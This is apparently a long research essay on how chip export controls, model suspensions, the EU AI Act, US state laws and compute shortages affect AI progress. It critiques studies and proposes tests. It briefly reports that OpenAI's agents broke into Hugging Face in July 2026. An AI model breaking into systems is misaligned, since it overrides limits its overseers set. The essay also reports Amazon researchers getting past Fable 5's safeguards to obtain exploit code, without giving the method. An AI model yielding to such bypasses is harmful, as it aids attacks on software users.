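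The actual difference is twelvefold, so the length of the two periods can't explain all of it. But GitHub records times in UTC. Unless the researchers converted them, the Chinese hours also cover the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York, and they would count a surge of interest in Berlin or Bangalore as Chinese.

The baseline week is also a problem. It was the week before the October 2022 rule and overlapped with China's National Day holiday, when many programmers are off work, so activity would have picked up afterwards even without the rule. The researchers also compared language-model projects with other projects, which should remove most of a holiday effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 don't include that correction.

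Other events fell inside the same windows. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, and a popular Chinese model is an obvious reason for Chinese programmers to copy code. The August and October 2022 windows also overlap, so some days in September count as "after" one event and "before" the next.

Jin and colleagues say the controls are "associated" with greater use of open models and avoid saying they caused it. One reason is that the Chinese government was already promoting open-source software in its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, before any of the four events. Chinese developers might have moved towards open models at about the same time even without the controls.

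The same paper counts research papers on ways to save computing power, such as compressing models or training only a small part of them. After the third quarter of 2022, China's output on these subjects grew relative to America's, as we would expect if scarcity redirected research. But the comparison uses the number of papers, not their share of all AI papers. China's total output was also growing quickly, so its efficiency papers could have increased without any shift in research focus.

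### From more research to better models

More R&D and more patents would speed up AI progress only if they reflected useful research that would not have happened otherwise. Some of the reported increase in R&D may be existing spending under a new label. From 2008, one year after the rule that Liu and colleagues studied, China taxed recognised high-tech companies at 15% instead of 25% if they reported enough R&D. A manufacturer could qualify partly by reclassifying engineers' salaries as R&D. Relabelling would distort the comparison only if importers of controlled goods took more advantage of the tax break than other firms. That's plausible, because the two groups bought different kinds of products and may have worked in different industries.

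Patents have a similar problem, since many Chinese local governments paid companies to file them. Comparing firms within the same county and year removes the effect of subsidies open to everyone, but not of extra support for products with military uses. Liu and colleagues also found an increase in patents that the Chinese patent office later granted. This makes simple copying a less likely explanation, but a valid subsidised patent may still be of little use.

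Genuine research can also go into replacing something that already exists. An engineer who spends a year getting a model to run on Huawei's chips is doing difficult work, but with Nvidia chips they could have spent that year improving the model. The suppliers' response in 2007 looks like such substitution, because almost all their extra patents were related to the controlled goods. Han, Jiang and Mei use patents from both countries to measure how much Chinese and American technology depend on each other. Their approach could help show whether new Chinese patents replace American technology or go beyond it, which a simple patent count can't show.

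Chinese industrial policy is another confounder because it grew during the same years as the chip controls. The government's main chip fund put about $20 billion into the industry in its first phase and another $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019. Bonnet and colleagues report that China's share of world chip production rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023. They attribute the rise to plants that companies had planned years earlier, but an analyst who looked only at the dates might have credited the October 2022 controls.

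Even if controls did cause a large increase in useful research, it might not make up for the lost chips. Suppose an AI developer responded by raising its research labour by 49%, while its computing power for experiments fell by half. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, software progress would change by a factor of:

1.49^0.55 × 0.5^0.45 = 0.91

Progress would be 9% slower despite the extra staff. If labour has a weight of only 0.25, the low end of the range that company budgets imply, progress would be 34% slower. The extra staff would fully offset a 39% loss of research compute in the first case and a 12% loss in the second.

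Jin and colleagues offer some evidence that activity in developer communities leads to better models. They compared 189 official open-weight models with 1,792 versions that users had adapted, and the best of these versions often matched or beat the originals on public tests. But with so many versions, a few would probably score higher by luck or by training on questions similar to those in the tests. The advantage was also largest for small models and shrank as models grew, so the comparison provides little evidence about frontier models.

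The evidence doesn't link each developer's loss of chips to the efficiency of its later models. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites DeepSeek's workaround for the H800's slow chip-to-chip connections as a case of innovation countering restrictions. But one company without a comparison can't show that DeepSeek became more efficient than it would have been without the restrictions.

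A fuller test would rank developers by the share of their planned computing power that a rule took away. It would then check whether the hardest-hit developers adopted more compute-saving methods than the others, and whether their models went on to score higher for the same training compute. Finally, it would subtract the cost of having less compute. With the rough conversion of 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm, the net effect is:

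change in score = 6.5 × ln(efficiency factor × compute factor)

If the rule halved a developer's training compute but scarcity made the developer 30% more efficient, its score would fall by about 2.8 points (6.5 × ln(1.3 × 0.5) ≈ −2.8), or about two and a half months of progress. To break even, the developer would need to be twice as efficient as it would have been without the rule.

Ranking the developers would be the hardest part, because companies rarely publish how many chips they had planned to buy.

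## Sudden loss of access to a model: Italy in 2023 and the Anthropic suspension of June 2026

A government can also cut off access to a finished AI model. The loss starts at a known hour and affects every user at once, so its effects are easier to study than those of a chip rule. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and a US order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. Researchers found small or inconsistent effects on programmers' work in both cases, and neither event lasted long enough to change AI progress measurably on benchmarks.

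### The order of June 12

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong ones and is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is for selected cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models |
| June 12 | The US Commerce Department restricted them, and Anthropic shut them off for all customers |
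| June 26 | The department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department withdrew the order |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of them.

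Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in the first step. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the same decision restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees.

Unlike Chinese chip buyers, users could hardly have seen the order coming, so they had no reason to prepare. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had for years told companies that remote access to software did not count as an export.

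The order was still a response to the models themselves. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, so the incident revealed no new ability. But officials would probably have cared much less about a way past a mediocre model's safeguards. The order is therefore endogenous in a study of AI progress, but close to exogenous in a study of how much code a programmer in Toronto finished that week, because the programmer's work did not cause it.

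The end date is less clean because users got back a slightly different product from the one they had lost. The government lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique in Amazon's report. The filter passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and it also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over OpenAI's use of personal data, and OpenAI shut out users in Italy. Access returned on April 28. The dispute was about privacy, so the timing probably had nothing to do with ChatGPT's skill at programming. But people in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and could get around the ban by disguising their location.

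*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares Italian programmers with Austrian and French ones, using the GitHub records of more than 8,000 people. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day was normally 2.4%. In Italy, it fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, and the difference nearly disappeared over the next three.

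Meanwhile, Italians searched Google much more often for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Their use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. The economists concluded that programmers had lost time looking for ways to bypass the block.

The economists tested four measures of activity in two groups of users, and the drop of half was the only significant result out of eight. If the ban had no effect and the eight tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about a third of the time.

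*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same economists, replaced that paper a year later. It covers more than 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison and looks at four working days before and after the ban. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians closed about a third fewer issues (bug reports and requests). Less experienced programmers became 8% to 9% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

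Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code, though they can't rule out that it was simply a distraction. When they corrected for the number of tests, only the results on accepted changes stayed clearly significant.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) objects that a few days are too short to judge software work, which runs in longer cycles. The study followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks: eight before the ban, four during it and four after. During the ban, Italians' coding activity fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries. They averaged about six recorded actions a week, so they lost roughly one action every two and a half weeks. They also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages. After the ban, their reviews and discussions of other people's code rose by 9.6%.

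That last result should make us cautious about the others, because whatever caused the rise could also have affected the comparison during the ban. In the researchers' model, the result comes from comparing the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it. Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so the two should look alike if only access mattered. Holidays may partly explain the rise, because France had three public holidays in those last four weeks and Italy had one. The researchers adjusted for the number of working days, but that doesn't capture the extra days people take off around a holiday.

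The studies also measure output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a programmer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted every action, which gives a few very busy people more influence. A modest loss over four weeks is compatible with no visible loss over four days. But even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since one study found that beginners did better without ChatGPT and the other that they benefited most from having it.

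### A study of the 2026 suspension

There seems to be only one study of the June 2026 suspension so far. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the fact that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can record which model helped to write a change. The affected group was 297 programmers who used Fable 5 in its first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and had no recorded use of Fable 5. Programmers on GitHub propose a change by opening a pull request, and someone then merges it into the project or turns it down. Hua checked whether each request was merged within seven days and estimated:

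merged = programmer + day + β₀ × before release + β₁ × first access + β₃ × restored access

The programmer term works like the firm term in the study of the 2007 rule, and the day term removes anything that affected everyone on the same date. The other three terms apply only to Fable 5 users and compare each period with the suspension. The average of β₁ and β₃ is the effect of having access. β₀ is a placebo test. It should be close to zero because nobody in the study had Fable 5 before its release or during the suspension.

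Fable 5 users almost entirely stopped using the model during the suspension. They named it in 82% of their recorded requests before the shutdown and in fewer than 1% during it, when most switched to Opus 4.8. But access to Fable 5 raised the share of merged requests by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), which was not significant. The placebo estimate of −2.6 points was also not significant, but it was larger in magnitude than the effect Hua was looking for.

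Fable 5 may still have been better than Opus 4.8. Programmers were already getting about 92% of their requests merged during the suspension, and in a sample of 2,019 requests, 95% of the merges were done by the programmer who wrote the request. The width of the interval implies that the study would usually detect only an effect of about four percentage points or more. For an effect that large, Fable 5 would have had to get half of the otherwise failed requests merged.

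Hua suggests that programmers mostly gave the models tasks that Opus 4.8 could already do. Five ordinary upgrades of Anthropic's models in 2026 support this. When programmers moved to the newer model, their merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with a much narrower interval of −1.9 to +0.2. But these programmers chose to switch, so the comparisons are less like an experiment.

Hua's counts of pull requests show why it helps to observe the return of a model as well as its loss. Fable 5 users opened an average of 4.8 requests a day before the release, about ten a day in the three days before the suspension, and 5.0 a day during it. When Fable 5 came back, they opened only 5.2 a day. The high number is partly a product of how Hua selected the programmers, who entered the group by being active on those three days. The drop at the shutdown, taken alone, would therefore overstate how much losing the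 model reduced their output.

The return was also incomplete. In the first two weeks of July, users named Fable 5 in only 27% of their recorded requests. Subscribers could spend no more than half their weekly allowance on it until July 7 and had to pay extra after that. Anthropic had also released another model, Sonnet 5, on June 30. Some customers may have decided not to depend on Fable 5 again. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that the shutdown proved to allied governments and businesses that they could lose a model within days and without warning.

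### Access to models as an input to AI research

The effect on AI progress depends mostly on whether AI researchers lost a useful tool. Rival developers probably didn't lose much, because Anthropic had deliberately made Fable 5 less helpful for building frontier language models. Anthropic did not tell users when this restriction applied. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the policy and complains that ordinary companies training small models can't tell whether it affects them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimates that the restriction affects 0.03% of traffic.

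The order probably mattered more inside Anthropic, where it barred foreign employees from the company's newest released models for two weeks. Suppose half the research staff were foreign and having to use older models made them 20% less productive. Research labour would then fall by 10%, as in the visa example, and software progress would slow by at most 5.6%. Over two weeks, Anthropic would lose less than one day of progress.

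Benchmarks could not detect even a far larger effect. If the order had stopped all AI research worldwide for the 18 days it lasted, the frontier would have gained about 0.7 fewer ECI points, at a rate of 15 points a year. That is about a tenth of the width of the 90% interval for Fable 5's score. Withdrawing a model doesn't lower the frontier on the index, because the model keeps its score. The best model available to the public did get worse, but only by slightly more than three points, because GPT-5.5 was still available.

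A short suspension can show how much the newest model adds for people who already use AI and can switch to the next best model. It can't show the value of having AI at all, because nobody lost every model. It also misses slow effects, such as when a researcher skips an experiment in June that would have led to a better model the following year. And it can exaggerate the loss if people postpone difficult work until the model returns.

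### A better test of the June suspension

Anthropic could run a more informative study with its own usage records and its customers' permission. It could compare customers who used Fable 5 heavily from June 9 to 12 with customers who first used it in July. The July group would be a good comparison because they also eventually wanted the newest model but had not started using it before the June suspension. Since early users may be more enthusiastic or skilled, the study should first check that the two groups' work followed similar trends in May.

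The daily outcomes should be measures with more room for improvement than the merge rate, such as the number of tasks finished, the hours and attempts each one took, and the share that passed tests or that another person approved. If Fable 5 helped mainly with hard problems, an average over all tasks would hide most of its value, so independent reviewers could grade the tasks by difficulty without knowing which model a customer had used.

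The study should also record which model each customer switched to, including models from other companies. The main estimate should cover everyone who lost access, including customers who found a good substitute, because being able to switch is part of why a shutdown does little harm. The study should also report separate figures for what customers used instead.

The return of Fable 5 serves as a second test, like the reversals of the chip controls. Customers who pay for each use are better to study than subscribers, because subscribers' plans limited how much they could use Fable 5 in July. Anthropic restored the model on its own services first and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. If that took several days, customers on those platforms could serve as a comparison group, because most of them presumably chose their cloud provider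 long before Fable 5 existed.

For AI research itself, the best comparison would be within Anthropic. If its American employees kept access to the models, the company could compare the code they wrote and the experiments they ran between June 12 and 26 with those of their foreign colleagues. That would be more direct evidence of how much the newest models speed up research than METR's estimate, which relies partly on judgement. American employees may have taken over tasks from foreign colleagues, which would exaggerate the difference, but comparing teams with many foreign members to teams with few would largely avoid this.

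## Regulation of AI developers in Europe and the United States

Governments rarely take a finished model away from its users. More often they require the developer to test, document and report on it. European rules have delayed several AI products in the EU, in one case by about a year and a half, but there is no good evidence that any law has slowed the growth of AI capabilities. The American laws are probably too light to do so, because they mostly require documents that the largest companies were already publishing.

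### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers must document how they built a model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

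The European Commission could not punish anyone for the first year, but since August 2, 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In June, the European Parliament had adopted changes to the AI Act that mainly gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

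The US has no comparable federal law, but three states have passed their own:

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document models; above the line, also test them and reduce risks | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
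| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet, so they could have changed AI progress so far only if developers prepared for them early.

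These duties can be light, as in California's SB 53. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of release, as part of the model card that most companies write anyway. An incident counts as critical mainly if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), the state said that this did not meet the threshold for a report.

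In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that such proposals failed across the states, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The Illinois audit requirement is the main exception. California and New York considered outside evaluations but dropped them from the final text.

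### How a law could affect capabilities

Complying with regulation takes people away from research, but probably not many. If a developer moved 2% of its researchers to compliance work, and labour's weight in software progress is between 0.25 and 0.55, that progress would slow by 0.5% to 1.1%, or two to four days a year.

**Limits on data.** Privacy law has limited the data available to an AI developer at least once. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts after a request from Ireland's data protection regulator, and it didn't go ahead until May 2025. Nobody outside Meta can say how much the posts would have improved its models, but the posts were a small part of the text available for training.

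**Investment.** Investors might put less money into a developer that faces fines or an uncertain launch. But developers in California can raise money from anywhere, and their investors have kept paying for more compute since these laws passed. There seems to be no study that separates the effect of AI laws on investment from the much larger effect of the AI boom.

**Delayed release.** A law can delay the release of a finished model everywhere or only in one region. A worldwide delay flattens the public frontier until the release, but a regional delay doesn't affect benchmark scores, because researchers test the model wherever it comes out first.

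A regional delay could still slow later models by reducing revenue. For example, a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and sells nothing there for three months loses 5% of a year's revenue. If it cut training compute by the same share, its next model would score about 0.3 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a loss of nine days of progress. The real loss would be smaller, because Europeans could keep paying for the developer's older models.

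### Late releases in the EU

Several companies have launched AI products late in the EU or withheld them, and have blamed its rules:

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from privacy regulators |
| Meta's assistant, Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Meta could not train on Europeans' posts and said the product would be second-rate without them |
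| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that accept images | September 2024 | Withheld; the licence excluded EU users | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition rules that could force Apple to weaken security |

These companies' problems came mostly from privacy law, and in Apple's case from the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors. None of the companies blamed the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which had not taken effect when they made their decisions. A study that measured the effect of "EU AI regulation" from the start of the AI Act would therefore miss the cause of the best-known delays.

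The dates in the table also make the law's effect look larger than it was. Google first offered Bard only in the US and Britain. Most other countries got it in May 2023, and the EU waited two months longer than they did, not four. Meta AI also reached other countries in stages.

The companies' explanations deserve some doubt as well. Apple and Meta were both in disputes with the Commission at the time, and telling Europeans that regulation was depriving them of new products helped their case. A company may also launch late because it has not finished translating a product or lacks the servers to run it. But Ireland's regulator confirmed that it had raised concerns with Google and Meta, so privacy law very likely caused at least part of those two delays.

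These delays hardly affected the best AI that Europeans could use. ChatGPT was available in the EU throughout Bard's absence, except for the four weeks in Italy. Llama 3.2 was not the best model of its time, and European researchers working on images could use models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### What the GDPR did to data use and apps

The best causal evidence on how a technology law changes firms' behaviour comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies collect, store and use personal data. It took effect on May 25, 2018, long enough ago for economists to measure its effects.

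*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms before and after the GDPR took effect, a difference-in-differences design. Two years after the law took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than they would have if they had followed the American trend. EU firms' storage could still have grown over this period. If American firms doubled theirs, for example, a 26% effect would leave EU firms storing 48% more than before.

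The economists then modelled data and computing as inputs to the information that a firm produces. They found that the two are strong complements, so a firm with less data also has less use for computing. They calculated that firms had responded as if the GDPR had made data 20% more expensive on average.

Two problems would make the estimated effect too small. American firms with European customers must also obey the GDPR, so some of the comparison group probably cut back too. The EU also adopted the law two years before it took effect, so some firms may have started deleting data early. The estimate could also be too large, because a firm that moved its data to a different cloud provider would look as if it had stopped storing it.

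*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store because of the GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, so when fewer apps launch, some that would have succeeded are lost too. In the paper's model of the market, app use falls by about a third in the long run.

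This is weaker causal evidence than the cloud study, because the store is global and there was no similar group of apps unaffected by the law. The result therefore depends mainly on the timing. In August 2018, Google also began requiring new apps to work with a recent version of Android, which could have discouraged some developers.

These percentages probably don't apply to frontier AI developers. The firms in the cloud study were mostly ordinary businesses that stored customer records, while frontier developers train mainly on public text, code and synthetic data. Frontier developers also need a certain amount of compute to compete, and can rent it outside the EU. If a developer did use 15% less training compute, it would lose about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or four weeks of progress.

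The app study is even less applicable to frontier AI. A programmer with a free app and a few hundred users may well give up when a new law requires paperwork, but Google won't abandon Gemini for that reason. The GDPR studies are therefore better evidence about small European AI companies than about the few global developers that set the pace of AI progress. Most small companies also fall below the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and so avoid its heaviest duties.

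The studies show that a law can have a large effect on what firms build even if it bans very little. A 20% increase in costs changed data use by a quarter. If a future AI law raised the cost of training by a similar share, developers would probably respond.

### Why comparing states doesn't work

Economists often compare states that passed a law with states that didn't, but a comparison like this would have no untreated group for frontier AI. SB 53 applies to developers based on their models and revenue, so it can cover a developer in Texas as well as one in California. Hardly any frontier developer would give up customers in California to avoid the law, and the same few companies will also have to obey the laws in New York and Illinois.

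Smaller developers are exempt from the main duties, but they make a poor comparison group. A company with revenue of $100 million differs from OpenAI in its compute, staff and strategy, and would probably have progressed differently even without the rules. Too few developers have revenue near the $500 million threshold to compare those just above it with those just below.

A before-and-after comparison for SB 53 has no clear starting date. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect in January 2026. Many companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the text of SB 53, major developers had already made this an industry practice, and Brookings notes that much of the law codifies what they claimed to do. If a developer was already doing nearly everything the law requires,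 the law can't have slowed it down much.

The timing of regulation also depends partly on AI progress. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered a compulsory review of the most capable models after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. The order it issued in June was voluntary, but a compulsory review would have been endogenous, like the rule on the H20 chip.

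The 2028 Illinois audits would be the best state measure to study because they add a real duty. But they will apply to all large developers at once, and developers have known about them since July 2026.

### A test at the compute thresholds

The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations allow a different kind of test, because a developer can train its model with slightly less compute to avoid a law. If many developers do this, there should be unusually many models just below a threshold and unusually few just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching and have used it for years to study how people adjust their incomes to tax brackets.

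An analyst would sort models by the logarithm of their training compute into narrow groups, or bins, and fit a smooth curve to the bins well away from the line. The curve estimates how many models each bin would contain without the law. Then:

avoidance = (models just below the line − expected number) + (expected number − models just above the line)

If every model that left the upper bin moved into the lower one, this formula counts each of them twice, so the analyst would divide the result by two.

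Suppose each bin covers a tenth of an order of magnitude, so the bins on either side of the EU's line run from 0.79 to 1 and from 1 to 1.26 times 10²⁵. Suppose also that each would contain six models without the law. If half the developers just above the line cut their compute to just below it, there would be nine models below and three above. Chance alone would put at least nine of the 12 models below the line 7% of the time, so this split would be only weak evidence that the law had an effect. With twice as many models, split 18 to six, the probability falls to 1%.

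There may eventually be enough models for this. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. If these were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, each bin would contain 5 to 15 models.

Measurement is the bigger problem. If an estimate of training compute is wrong by a factor of two, the model moves by three bins, which is enough to hide the whole pattern. Epoch AI also warns that its database is less likely to include models trained with less compute, because they attract less attention and their developers document them less often. A shortage of recorded models below the line would partly cancel out any bunching there. The analyst would need figures from the developers or from the Commission, which developers must notify when a model crosses the EU's line.

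Models may cluster near a legal threshold because developers like round numbers or build models to fit a standard number of chips. An analyst should run placebo tests to help rule out these explanations, looking for the same pattern at thresholds that no law uses, such as 3 × 10²⁵, and among models from before 2023. A change in California's law would allow another test. Starting by January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. If the law is causing the cluster, it should shift when the legislature changes the threshold.

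Staying under the threshold would also make a model less capable. Cutting a model from 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations to just under 10²⁶ would lower its expected score by about 1.7 points, or six weeks of progress. Cutting one from 3 × 10²⁶ would lower the score by about seven points, or six months. A leading developer seems very unlikely to accept either loss to avoid publishing a report, so any bunching below the threshold should come mainly from models that would have been barely over it.

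### Anthropic's models below 10²⁶

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This resembles the excess of models below California's threshold that the test predicts. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, as California's definition does, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving a stage of training out of the count.

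Efficiency gains explain the statement at least as well. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer in late 2026 can do with 10²⁶ operations what would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ a year earlier. Kaplan gives this explanation too, attributing most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes an example from his data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Anthropic released all three before California passed its law.

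The details also fit efficiency better than an attempt to avoid the law. Kaplan wrote that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations, whereas a developer trying to avoid the law would stop just short of that threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is still at five times the EU's threshold, where the duties are heavier. Anthropic also had little to gain from avoiding SB 53, which it publicly supported, because it already published a safety framework and long reports on its models.

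Kaplan's statement gives no compute figure for any individual model, so it doesn't rule out that Anthropic kept some of them below California's threshold to avoid the law. Outsiders can't reliably estimate these figures. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about three times the threshold. After Kaplan's statement, he concluded that several of them were probably below it. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the training compute for each model from 2025 and 2026. If its models were just as far below the threshold in the year before SB 53 took effect, the law is unlikely to be the reason they stayed below it.

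If, as Kaplan's statement suggests, most of the year's Claude models fell below 10²⁶ operations, SB 53's duties for individual models did not apply to them, so their scores can't be used to test whether those duties slow developers down.

### Could regulation speed up progress?

Supporters of regulation sometimes argue that it helps innovation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in autumn 2026 that good regulation builds the trust innovation depends on (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A hospital or bank might buy more AI services if it knew someone had checked them, and the developer could spend the extra revenue on compute. Clear rules might also encourage investment, because companies would know what they had to comply with.

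These effects are possible, but the evidence for them is no better than the evidence for a slowdown. Virkkunen asserted the effect without measuring it. The effect would also have to be large to matter. If trust raised a developer's revenue by 10% and the developer increased its training compute by the same share, its next model would gain about 0.6 points, or 16 days of progress. Sales of AI services have grown so fast without such rules that it would be very hard to detect an extra 10% and attribute it to a law.

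Developers seem to value certainty. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress turn the main state laws into a federal one and then stop the states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI did not expect the existing duties to slow it down much. The proposal is weaker evidence that regulation helps, because OpenAI may have mainly wanted to prevent stricter laws, and a large company can bear fixed costs more easily than a small competitor.

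A law doesn't automatically create certainty, either. Meta complained that European rules were unpredictable, and in 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's timetable only weeks before major parts were due to apply. The GDPR is also a discouraging precedent for the argument about trust. The EU promised in its preamble that stronger privacy protection would create the trust the digital economy needed, and the law replaced differing national rules with a single set. If the two GDPR studies are right, firms still used less data and computing afterwards, and developers launched fewer apps.

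## Changes in the supply of computing power

Hardly any laws have changed how much computing power AI developers have, but a shortage of chips or electricity could. If computing power grew half as fast as it does now, AI progress would probably slow, with estimates of the slowdown ranging from about a quarter to a half. The 2026 shortage doesn't narrow that range, because AI's own success caused it.

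### From compute growth to the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how METR's time horizon would respond to slower growth in compute. They start with two equations. The first is:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the quality of the algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on compute. The product AC is therefore effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

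yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers use for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Researchers don't appear in the equation because the theory assumes that progress is limited by compute rather than by the number of people.

The result follows in four steps, where "growth" means the yearly change in a quantity's natural logarithm:

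1. A and C appear in the first equation only as a product, so a 1% improvement in algorithms helps as much as 1% more training compute. If either one lengthens the horizon by ε percent, then growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A).
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If A grows too slowly, this ratio rises and A speeds up. If A grows too fast, the ratio falls and A slows down. A therefore settles at the rate that keeps the ratio constant, which is growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E. At recent growth rates, this takes a matter of months.
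3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, C and E both grow as fast as the total. Then growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute.
4. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon grew at a steady rate, and so did OpenAI's research compute. Both can be true only if ε stayed constant too. Growth in the horizon is therefore proportional to growth in compute.

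Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months. If the growth of compute halves, so that it only doubles each year, growth in the horizon also halves and its doubling time rises to 14 months. Starting from one hour, the horizon would reach nearly 11 hours after two years at the old pace, but 3.3 hours at the new one. Developers would still add chips every year in the slower case, but not fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

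### The check on Llama and Qwen

The theory requires ε to be the same for small and large models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained models of several sizes with the same methods, so differences within a family come mostly from compute. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

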